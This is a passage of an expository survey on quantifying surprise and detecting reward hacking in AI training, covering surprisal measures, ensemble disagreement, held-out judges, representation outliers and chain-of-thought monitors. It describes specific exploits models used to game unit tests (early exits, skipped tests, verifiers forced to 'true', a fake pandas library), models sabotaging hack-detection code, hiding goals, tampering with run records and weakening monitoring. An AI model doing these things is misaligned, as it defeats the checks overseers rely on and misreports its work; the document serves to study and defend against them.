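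Surprise may also depend on importance. In *What Makes Something Surprising?* (2022), Baras and Na'aman point out that nobody is surprised that the paper's abstract contains exactly 190 words, even though readers have no reason to expect that number. They conclude that a surprising fact must be both unexpected and significant to the person. Altered tests matter to a designer because they make the score worthless. None of the formulas in the table includes significance, so the designer has to supply it by choosing which hypotheses to track. For example, "walnut" would have some Bayesian surprise for a designer who tracked hypotheses about which nouns the model tends to use.

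### Easy to describe, hard to produce

The cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles explains the fives without any rival hypothesis. He developed his Simplicity Theory to predict which events people choose to tell others about, as *Emotion in good luck and bad luck* (2011) describes. It defines the unexpectedness of a situation $s$ as

$$U(s) = C_W(s) - C_D(s).$$

*Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023) describes the generation complexity $C_W$ as the length of the shortest account of how the world could have produced the situation, and the description complexity $C_D$ as the length of the shortest description that picks it out. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) puts the generation complexity of every draw at about $6\log_2 49$, or 34 bits. An ordinary draw takes about as many bits to describe, so it isn't unexpected. The draw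 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would be very unexpected, because the description "one to six" takes only a few bits.

Producing the name "walnut" takes 10 bits, and specifying it among 1,024 nouns also takes 10, so its unexpectedness, the difference between the two, is zero. If the noun happens to be the designer's surname, producing it still takes 10 bits, but the designer can describe it as "my name", which might take 3 bits, so its unexpectedness is 7. Altered tests are similarly unexpected if "it changed the tests" is also a 3-bit description. Unlike Bayesian surprise, this measure detects a coincidence even when the designer has no hypothesis about its cause.

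The figure of 3 bits is a guess, and the need to guess is the main difficulty with the theory. No program can compute the length of the shortest description in general, and that length depends on the language and on what the observer already knows. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* accepts that both complexities depend on the observer. *From Probabilistic Programming to Complexity-based Programming* (2023) treats Bayes' rule as a special case of unexpectedness that requires someone to name a candidate cause. When a designer can name the cause and its probability, as with the file permissions, Bayesian surprise is much easier to calculate.

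### Surprise accounting

An outcome is usually less surprising once someone explains it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, uses this to grade explanations of neural networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines total surprise as the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains after accepting it. An explanation is surprising to the extent that it contains details that could have been different.

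ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise remaining | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit match up in a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
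| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all the patterns in place, the bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half. One of them is always TRUE, so the final OR is too. The pattern of NOT gates barely improves the total by itself, but it makes the complete explanation possible.

The same accounting works for the coding task. Suppose a program passes all 30 yes-or-no tests but then gets only 6 of 10 new questions right. If every answer were a coin toss, these results would carry 40 bits. Each explanation's total is the number of bits needed to specify it, given the designer's probabilities, plus the number it leaves unexplained. The intended algorithm, with a 1% error rate, takes 0.15 bits to specify but leaves 27.1, nearly all of them from the four wrong answers. Altered tests take 10 bits and leave another 10 if the program guesses at new questions.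 A stored table takes 6.8 bits and also leaves 10, so its total of 16.8 is the lowest. The explanation with the lowest total is also the one with the highest posterior probability.

The circuit took 23 bits to explain because ARC made 21 random choices to build half of it and then copied that half in negated form, so a shorter explanation was unlikely to exist. ARC suggests comparing the total number of bits with the amount of optimisation that produced a behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation. For a network that has memorised facts, a lookup table may therefore be a good enough explanation.

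### One program or a thousand

Wang and colleagues object that the usual measures all assess one observation at a time. They also argue that Bayesian surprise fades with experience, because new data hardly change settled beliefs. For example, when physicists found that the J particle lived unusually long, a strict Bayesian with a lot of earlier data on particle lifetimes would barely have changed their mind.

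Designers can miss a slow drift if they look only at the surprisal of single programs. Suppose that stored tables rise from 0.9% of programs to 5%, while the other three kinds keep their proportions to one another. Each stored table still has a surprisal of 6.8 bits, but designers can detect the change by adding up the surprisals of many programs. Wang and colleagues define a cumulative measure of this kind. Under the designers' original probabilities, 1,000 programs should total about 520 bits, give or take 37. After the drift, they would total about 780. A total far below 520 would mean that the model now almost always used the intended algorithm.

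Wang and colleagues' own proposal uses mutual information, which measures how much an input $x$ reveals about an output $y$:

$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x),$$

where $H$ is entropy, or average surprisal. Mutual-information surprise is the change in the estimate of $I$ when $m$ new observations join the first $n$. They interpret a large rise as enlightenment and a fall as frustration. In coding, $x$ could be the task and $y$ the kind of solution. If a model uses the intended algorithm everywhere, the mutual information is zero. If it learns to alter the tests in exactly the 10% of tasks that allow it, the mutual information rises to 0.47 bits, because the task now predicts the solution.

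To decide when a change is large enough to matter, Wang and colleagues prove that if the true mutual information has stayed the same, the estimate should change by

$$\ln\frac{n+m}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{\sqrt{2m\ln(2/\rho)}\,\ln(n+m)}{n+m}$$

with probability at least $1-\rho$. For 20 new programs after 1,000 old ones and $\rho = 0.05$, the allowed range is from −0.06 to 0.10 nats. They report that a system using this rule learned more stably and predicted more accurately than systems using the older measures, in artificial tests and in a simulation of mapping pollution.

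The theorem assumes that there are far more possible inputs and outputs than observations. Grouping solutions into four kinds violates this assumption because it allows only four outputs. Treating every distinct program as its own output satisfies it, but if no task or program repeats, the standard estimate of mutual information from $n$ observations is exactly $\ln n$, whatever the programs do. Designers would therefore need a different threshold to use the method on grouped solutions.

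It also needs at least two new observations, because Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from one observation whether it is informative or a mistake. That is reasonable for an automated laboratory taking noisy measurements. But when the solution is a program, a person can open the file and see whether the program changed the tests, so one case is often enough.

### Sorting programs into kinds

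Every formula in this family requires a list of possible outcomes, but programs are not already grouped into outcomes. Any long program is improbable as an exact text, so the designer has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that count as the same solution.

Grouping outcomes differently can reverse their ranking by surprisal. Suppose the designer divides the intended algorithm into 1,000 equally likely versions that differ in layout and naming. Each version has a probability of 0.0009 and a surprisal of 10.1 bits, slightly more than altered tests. Merging outcomes lowers their surprisal. If the designer groups stored tables and altered tests as "cheating", the group has a probability of 0.01, and the surprisal of altered tests falls from 10 bits to 6.6.

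Dividing programs by layout doesn't change the Bayesian surprise, because layout doesn't depend on whether the tests can be changed. Merging stored tables and changed tests under the label "cheating" affects it more. Most programs with that label would be stored tables, which a model can write without touching the test files. If permission to change the tests doesn't affect the relative frequencies of the other three solutions, the label raises the probability that the tests can be changed only from 1% to 11%, and the Bayesian surprise drops from 6.6 bits to 0.24.

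Designers should therefore sort programs into kinds by differences that would change what they do next, such as whether a program works on new inputs and whether it edited the tests. They also need a rule for mixtures, such as a program that stores some answers and finds the rest by brute force. If they settle these questions only after seeing the output, they can make almost any program look surprising or ordinary.

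### Getting probabilities from designers

People find it hard to tell small probabilities apart, but the formulas are sensitive to the differences. A designer who says 0.0001 instead of 0.001 adds 3.3 bits of surprise. Asking for comparisons can help, for example whether the designer would rather bet on altered tests or on drawing the one red ball from a bag of 1,000.

Surprisal itself can serve as an incentive for honesty. Suppose each designer pays a penalty equal to the surprisal, under their stated probabilities $Q$, of whatever the model does. If their real beliefs are $P$, the penalty they expect is

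$$-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 Q(y) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

which is smallest when $Q = P$. Someone who thinks that altered tests have a probability of 0.001 but reports zero risks an infinite penalty.

Checking such a forecast takes a lot of data. Even if one program in 1,000 alters the tests on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000. Sampling is also a slow way to measure how often the model itself would do something very rare. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at ARC, reports that methods that look inside a network did better at this than simple sampling. Such methods would estimate the model's actual rate of altering tests, which may be far from what anyone expected.

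A team also has to decide how to combine its members' forecasts. If one designer assigns altered tests a probability of 0.01 and another assigns 0.0001, the average probability corresponds to 7.6 bits, but the average of their surprisals is 10 bits. Averaging the probabilities comes closer to measuring whether anyone on the team expected the outcome, because the less surprised designer's forecast dominates the average.

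### A language model in the designer's place

Few designers will write forecasts for thousands of tasks. A language model could supply the probabilities instead, but they may differ from the designer's. A model trained on many accounts of reward hacking might give altered tests a probability of 5%, or 4.3 bits of surprise, when the designer would have given them about 0.1%, or 10 bits.

Chhibber and colleagues tested how well two older algorithms predict surprise. They showed 106 people facts from Wikipedia and compared their reactions with the algorithms' rankings. One algorithm scored a fact by how little an article resembled the others in its category, and its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with people's average judgements. Adjusting for topic familiarity raised the correlation to 0.33, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Participants were much less likely to be surprised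 by a fact they said they already knew. A general measure of oddness therefore can't stand in for a particular designer unless it also accounts for what that designer knows.

Another likely error is measuring novelty instead of surprise. Barto and colleagues distinguish novelty, which means that someone hasn't met a thing before, from surprise, which requires an expectation that turns out wrong. A language model that searches a library of past programs for a match is measuring novelty. But a designer who has seen altered tests a hundred times on other projects may still be astonished to find them in a task where the files were supposed to be locked.

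Current language models can also misapply a definition of surprise. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), language-model agents drew on a shared canvas, guided by Dessalles's definition of unexpectedness. They often confused having a short description with looking plain. The two can differ, since a chessboard looks busy but takes only a word to describe.

A team that uses a model to stand in for the designers could check it by having the designers write forecasts for a random sample of tasks and comparing the model's probabilities with theirs. If the two differ by several bits on the rare solutions, the model's figures don't measure the designers' surprise.

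### Solutions that are not on the list

The four probabilities in the coding example add up to 1, so any fifth kind of solution has a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. Suppose the model passes in a way the designer never imagined, by crashing the grader so that the crash counts as success. An infinite surprisal would wrongly imply that the designer had considered this solution and ruled it out.

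Reserving some probability for "anything else" avoids infinite surprise. If the designer reserves 0.5%, the crashed grader gets 7.6 bits, oddly fewer than altered tests, because the reserve covers every unlisted solution at once. The 7.6 bits are best read as a minimum, since the forecast doesn't specify how much of the 0.5% belongs to the crash alone.

Bayesian surprise cannot be calculated for an unlisted solution unless the designer has said how likely "anything else" is under each hypothesis. Baras suggests that people can still reasonably doubt their assumptions before they have thought of an alternative. Designers should therefore record that the solution was unlisted, note its minimum surprisal, and add its kind to the list before the next forecast.

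## Distance and disagreement as warning signals during training

Few designers can forecast every reply a model writes during training, so researchers have looked for warning signals that a program can compute. Such a signal must measure how extreme or unexpected a solution is without access to the true objective. It must change early enough for engineers to stop the run or inspect the replies, and it must rise more for exploits than for ordinary progress, because successful training also changes the policy.

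Exploits can spread quickly during training, so the timing of checks matters. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled replies hack the reward. A model that hardly hacks at first may find an exploit and soon use it often, and changing only the learning rate can markedly alter the course of a run. If an exploit starts in one reply in 1,000 and doubles in frequency every 10 steps, it will appear in more than half of all replies after 90 steps. An engineer who checks every 100 steps might therefore see nothing wrong at one check and find hacking in most replies at the next.

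### Nine flawed rewards

In an early systematic test in 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic response, glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Four proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, four replaced or omitted part of the goal, and one measured speed only near where traffic merges. For each proxy, they trained policies whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

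In five of the nine cases, larger policies earned less true reward. In four of those five, including the cars that stopped on the ramp, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain policy size, so the trend among smaller policies was little help in predicting it. The proxy and the true reward usually stayed positively correlated even in the trained policies. The count of five also leaves out some exploits, such as one in Riverraid. Larger policies there generally did better on both rewards, but some agents found a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could destroy it.

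Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could spot the bad policies without seeing the true reward. It had access to a trusted policy, a fairly small one that people had checked and found acceptable. The detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ that the unknown and trusted policies gave to each action in the current state. It used one of two distances:

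$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad \text{Hellinger} = \tfrac12\sum_a\big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. Unlike KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and the Hellinger distance stay finite when one policy does something the other never does. For a car that stops 90% of the time and a trusted one that stops 1% of the time, the JSD is 0.50 out of a possible 0.69 nats, and the Hellinger distance is 0.59 out of a possible 1.

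A policy's anomaly score was either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these distances over a run. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
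| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Mean JSD did best on the bottleneck task and slightly worse than guessing on the pandemic task. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one test. Mean JSD may have done poorly on the pandemic task because averaging hides brief departures. If two policies differ by 0.6 on 5 days out of 200 and agree on the rest, the mean distance is 0.015 and the range is 0.6. If they differ by 0.05 every day, the mean rises to 0.05 and the range falls to zero. The larger pandemic policies imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones did, which could produce a few days of strong disagreement.

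The samples are too small to establish which detector is better. The bottleneck task had 9 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, so an AUROC of 88.9% means the detector ordered 24 of the 27 pairs correctly. Random scores would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on that task and 17 on the pandemic task. The 45.2% is therefore compatible with guessing, and the 88.9% is just under two standard deviations above the 50% average.

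One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark excluded any that seemed ambiguous, which probably made detection easier. The detectors also examined finished policies of different sizes, so the results don't show how early in a run the distance would have risen.

These distances measure how rare a policy's behaviour is under a reference policy. An excellent policy may be as far from a mediocre trusted one as an exploit is, and in later experiments KL divergence rose equally in language models that hacked their reward and models that didn't. The detectors also compare actions, whereas the χ² guarantee is about how often a policy visits each state and action.

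More recent benchmarks are larger and mostly test detectors that judge content. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven datasets. Off-the-shelf language models reached AUROCs between 0.817 and 0.962 on it, but the four strongest models were less accurate on the two sources with long sessions of tool use.

### Disagreement among reward models

Another group of signals comes from the scorer. If several reward models learn from the same preferences but disagree about a new reply, the data probably didn't determine how to score it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes an experiment with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in three ways:

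$$\bar R = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \bar R - \lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

Suppose four models give a reply 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another reply 2.5. The first reply scores higher when we use the mean, by 3 to 2.5. The second scores higher when we use the minimum or the third formula with $\lambda = 0.5$, which reduces the first reply's score to 1 because its variance is 4.

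To imitate disagreement among people, the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels. With these labels, best-of-$n$ sampling against the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but sampling against either of the two cautious combinations didn't, even with 12,500 replies per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

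The variance among the five models is a possible warning signal. It nearly tripled while a policy optimised their mean in the run with clean labels, and it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold in the run with flipped labels. An alarm set at a fixed level would behave very differently in the two runs, so engineers would do better to track the change in variance from its starting value.

Shared pretraining limits how much reward models can differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary preference data. Yet two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best, and agreement fell further during reinforcement learning. When the largest reward models selected summaries, those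 chosen by ensembles with varied pretraining beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

Measuring this disagreement requires care. Preference data determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so two models can rank all replies identically and still give very different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

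Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in a chatbot's preference data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training with the ensemble or with any one of three of its members. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Every member scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement between them gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement can therefore fail as a warning for the replies furthest from that data.

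Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this. Take any set of scores, add some quantity to each reply's true quality and subtract the same quantity from every judge's error. All the scores stay exactly as they were, so they can't reveal which version is true. If each of $J$ judges makes a shared error $c$ plus an independent error $u$ of its own, then

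$$\text{variance of the average error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

If a panel of five judges has a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, its average error has a variance of 1.02 and its disagreement is 0.08. If a second panel of five has no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, its average error has a variance of 0.2 and its disagreement is 0.8. The first panel's average error has about five times the variance of the second's, but its members disagree only a tenth as much.

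Real judges share much of their error. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, averaging four judges reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have. Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, a policy trained on it approaches the policy that the biased average favours.

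Judges from different developers can also fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward was the average score from four evaluators, the model itself and three from other developers. The average kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Searching for bad replies with high scores can fail in the same way if the search relies on an ensemble. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) acknowledges that its search may miss replies that every reward model overrates, and the method takes about three times as much compute as standard training.

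### A scorer kept out of training

Engineers can also score the policy's replies with a reward model that plays no part in training, and track the gap between its scores and those of the training reward model. The gap estimates how much of an extreme score is error. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the held-out scorer was the gold reward model, which defined true quality, so the gap measured exploitation exactly.

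The gap can widen while true quality keeps rising, for example in regressional Goodhart. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning had a larger gap than best-of-$n$ sampling at first but reached a higher peak gold score. Whether the held-out score is rising or falling is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

Outside such experiments, the held-out scorer has errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues compared an evaluator trained on the same preferences as their reward models with a general language model that had never seen those preferences, and the general model detected more hacking. But independence doesn't make a judge accurate. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Random error in a held-out judge also looks the same as an error that all the other judges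 share, so a gap between its scores and theirs may come from the held-out judge itself.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a panel of held-out judges on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. During training, a language model called the verifier decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from different developers checked the same criteria, and the researchers calculated

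$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and $J$ is 1 if all three judges reject it. Using only new credits separates what the policy is currently learning from errors in grading its earlier behaviour.

With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The increase coincided with a decline on a separate medical benchmark, where the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. An alarm set at 50% would have gone off at the first check in science but only later in medicine.

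The panel failed when the rubric was at fault, because the judges used the same rubric as the verifier. Even after training with the stronger verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes detecting such hacking in training data as largely unexplored and offers a testbed with planted verifier biases.

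The panel is also expensive, since each check needs three calls to a leading model for every criterion of every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs only the policy's own probabilities. They give the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. As the difference shrinks, the policy is writing more as it would with the rubric. In four runs, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak verifiers' scores kept rising almost to the end of the runs. But because the signal depends on the rubric, it probably can't detect faults that the rubric omits.

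Engineers can sometimes measure a scorer's errors before training starts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a setting where the true reward of every reply is known exactly, and its audit compares each verifier's scores with the true rewards on generated examples. Two verifiers that scored replies too high, through different mechanisms, both led to hacking. Figures from Mahmoud and colleagues fit this pattern. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, compared with about 5% for the stronger verifier in both fields.

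### Outliers in a reward model's representation

A reward model converts each reply into a list of numbers before it computes a score, and a hacked reply might have unusual numbers even if its score looks fine. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a method called InfoRM. It trains the reward model to keep only the information that predicts people's preferences, a technique called an information bottleneck.

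They then collect the representations of replies from the model before reinforcement learning, and calculate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new representation $s$ is

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

Mahalanobis distance accounts for which features usually vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. The second is much larger because high values of both features often occur together, while a high value of one with a low value of the other is extremely rare.

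If the original representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, $d^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. Miao and colleagues flag a reply if a distance as large as its own would occur less than 1% of the time. In the two-feature example, the limit on $d^2$ is 9.2, so only (2, −2) is flagged. The warning signal is the share of replies flagged, which should be about 1% at the start of training.

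Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. When they trained with an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Replies that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were much further from the centre than other replies, while normal replies from the trained models stayed close to the original models' replies. On this evidence, the signal separates exploits from ordinary progress better than distance between policies does. But GPT-4's labels were based on familiar faults such as excessive caution, repetition and irrelevance, so the result may not extend to a new kind of exploit.

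The method also depends on the representation and the distance measure. In an ordinary reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked replies, and *InfoRM* (2024), the first version of the work, warned that its detector might not apply to reward models without the bottleneck. Neither ordinary distance nor the angle between representations separated the hacked replies clearly.

This signal measures how extreme a reply is by its distance from the earlier model's replies. It provides the three things needed to define the observed range, which are a set of features, a distance measure and a limit. However, the earlier model's replies may not have been checked against the true objective. The signal could also flag a good answer because it is of a new kind.

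### Training against the signal

Engineers may want to subtract a warning signal from the reward. Pan and colleagues suggested this use for their detectors, but pointed out that the policy would then optimise against them. In the ensemble experiments with flipped labels, variance rose by only about 20% when it was penalised, compared with 2.5-fold when it was not. This is good if the policy has stopped exploiting individual reward models, but the gold score still declined somewhat without a KL penalty. Low variance is therefore weak evidence of safety in a run that penalises variance.

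Miao and colleagues also turned their distance measure into a penalty, and the share of outliers stayed low throughout training. They had separate evidence that the penalty helped. On prompts testing harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred replies from a model trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and replies from one trained without it in 16%. The rest were ties.

The outcome is worse when a policy can reach an exploit that the detector misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising detectable hacks produced policies that used undetectable ones at a high rate. The detector would have flagged fewer hacks while the hacking continued, so a team that penalises one signal needs a second signal that it keeps out of the reward.

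## Reading a model's reasoning and outputs for unexpected solutions

Distance and disagreement can show that a reply is unusual, but not what the model did. That requires reading the transcript, which records the task, the model's written reasoning, the commands it ran and its final answer. A training run produces far more transcripts than people can read, so laboratories use a second language model to do most of the reading.

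### A reader with instructions

The second model, which researchers usually call a monitor, receives a transcript and instructions. It returns a verdict, often with a suspicion score and a short explanation. Engineers choose a cut-off score, and people read the transcripts that score above it.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. To judge the latter, a reader needs some account of what the designers intended. The system's instructions supply this account, so the reader uses them in place of the designer's model of the task.

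Suppose the instructions forbid editing the tests, storing the expected answers and ending the test program early. The reader would let through GenProg's "repaired" sorting program, which returned an empty list, because it does none of these. A reader told to check whether the program would still do its job on other inputs should flag it. A list of forbidden actions is easier to apply consistently, but it covers only the exploits that the designers have already thought of. The general check can catch new ones, but the reader has to work out for itself what the program's job is.

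Engineers want the reader to flag stored answers even if they are familiar and to pass a sound program even if its method is bizarre, so the verdict doesn't measure how surprising a solution is. However, it is hard to tell a good new solution from an exploit.

Instructions have an advantage over a written forecast because engineers can revise them and reread the same transcripts, as OpenAI did after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

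### Monitoring a reasoning model while it trained

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the transcripts of a stronger reasoning model from the same line as o1 and o3-mini. Many of the stronger model's training tasks required it to write code that would pass unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour.

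Two exploits became widespread during the run. In one, the model's code ended the program before all the tests had run, with an exit code of 0, which by convention means success, so the grader counted the tests as passed. In the other, the code raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. The model found most of the exploits in a few environments where a real solution was too hard for it, then started using them in many others.

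The researchers also found less common exploits:

- The model rewrote a verification function so that it always returned "true".
- It wrote empty stand-ins for functions that the tests barely checked.
- Its code read the test file while running and extracted the expected values.
- It found a compiled copy of the reference solution, decompiled it and copied the code.
- It created a fake version of the data-analysis library pandas to get the tests to pass.

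A designer might have predicted the stored values, but the fake library is harder to predict, and a reader checking against a fixed list of forbidden acts might well have missed it.

Baker and colleagues measured the value of the reasoning by testing readers on transcripts that contained the two widespread exploits. A reader that saw the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of them, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions and the final output. The reasoning helped so much because the model often stated its plan outright. For example, a line of code that ends a program can be innocent, but a reader can tell it is an exploit when the sentence before it gives the model's plan to get round the tests.

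Out of 1,000 hacked transcripts, the reader with 95% recall would miss 50 and the reader with 60% recall would miss 400. This difference matters less when an exploit is already widespread than when it is rare. If the misses are independent, a reader with 60% recall has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of five hacked transcripts, and one flag may be enough for an engineer to find the loophole. If the exploit occurs in only one transcript in 1,000, a 95% chance of at least one flag requires reading about 3,200 transcripts at 95% recall and about 5,000 at 60%. But misses may not be independent. If the reader classifies a certain exploit as legitimate, it will miss it every time, and reading more transcripts won't help.

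The result also depended on the stronger model writing down what it was doing. GPT-4o, the weaker of the two, might have struggled to work this out from a long piece of code alone.

### Hacking in Anthropic's training environments

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack. They gave a model documents or prompts describing some exploits, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that had been used to train Claude and that they knew were vulnerable. One exploit was the early exit that OpenAI had seen. Another returned an object that counts as equal to whatever a test compares it with, and a third altered the testing software's report.

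As expected, the model learned to hack. At about the same time, it began to behave worse in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. A laboratory that uses its own models to build tools for reading model reasoning and outputs therefore has reason to worry that the models might sabotage those tools.

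Some problems were visible only in a model's reasoning. When asked about its goals, one model reasoned that its real goal was to break into Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to be helpful.

The researchers greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The transcripts still contained much the same exploits. Whether the instructions permit an exploit can therefore affect what a model learns from it, so a reader needs to see those instructions to judge a transcript properly.

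Anthropic supplied the knowledge of the exploits and chose the environments, so the study can't show how often hacking arises unprompted in an ordinary run, or that it always has these effects. In work published in March 2026, OpenAI ran some of the same tests on a model from the training of o3 and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning in those tests. The two findings are compatible because successful reward hacking had stayed very low over the stretch of training OpenAI examined.

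### What laboratories report about their own runs

The system cards that laboratories published with new models in 2026, which describe each model's testing and safety, include some results from reading training transcripts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes "answer thrashing". In one example, the model worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 24 but kept writing 48, the wrong answer that a faulty training label had rewarded, and it wrote several lines of apparent frustration about this. The unexpected reasoning pointed to an error in the task. Engineers who read only the final answer would have missed the error, since 48 earned full marks.

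Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the model of that name, has a section on specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is significantly harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that its agents have tried to tamper with their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The report also says that the agents' reasoning was still transparent in these cases, and that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning.

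OpenAI's most detailed description of its reading system covers the company's internal use of its models rather than training runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Recorded incidents are a good test of whether a reader can recognise known exploits, but not new ones.

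### Reasoning about graders

Without waiting for an exploit, a reader can also look for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or watched when the task itself hasn't raised the subject. This is the topic of OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the work on o3 mentioned above. In an impossible coding task, for example, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch its way round the requirements. Reasoning fits this description even if the model is wrong about the grader or doesn't believe it is in a test.

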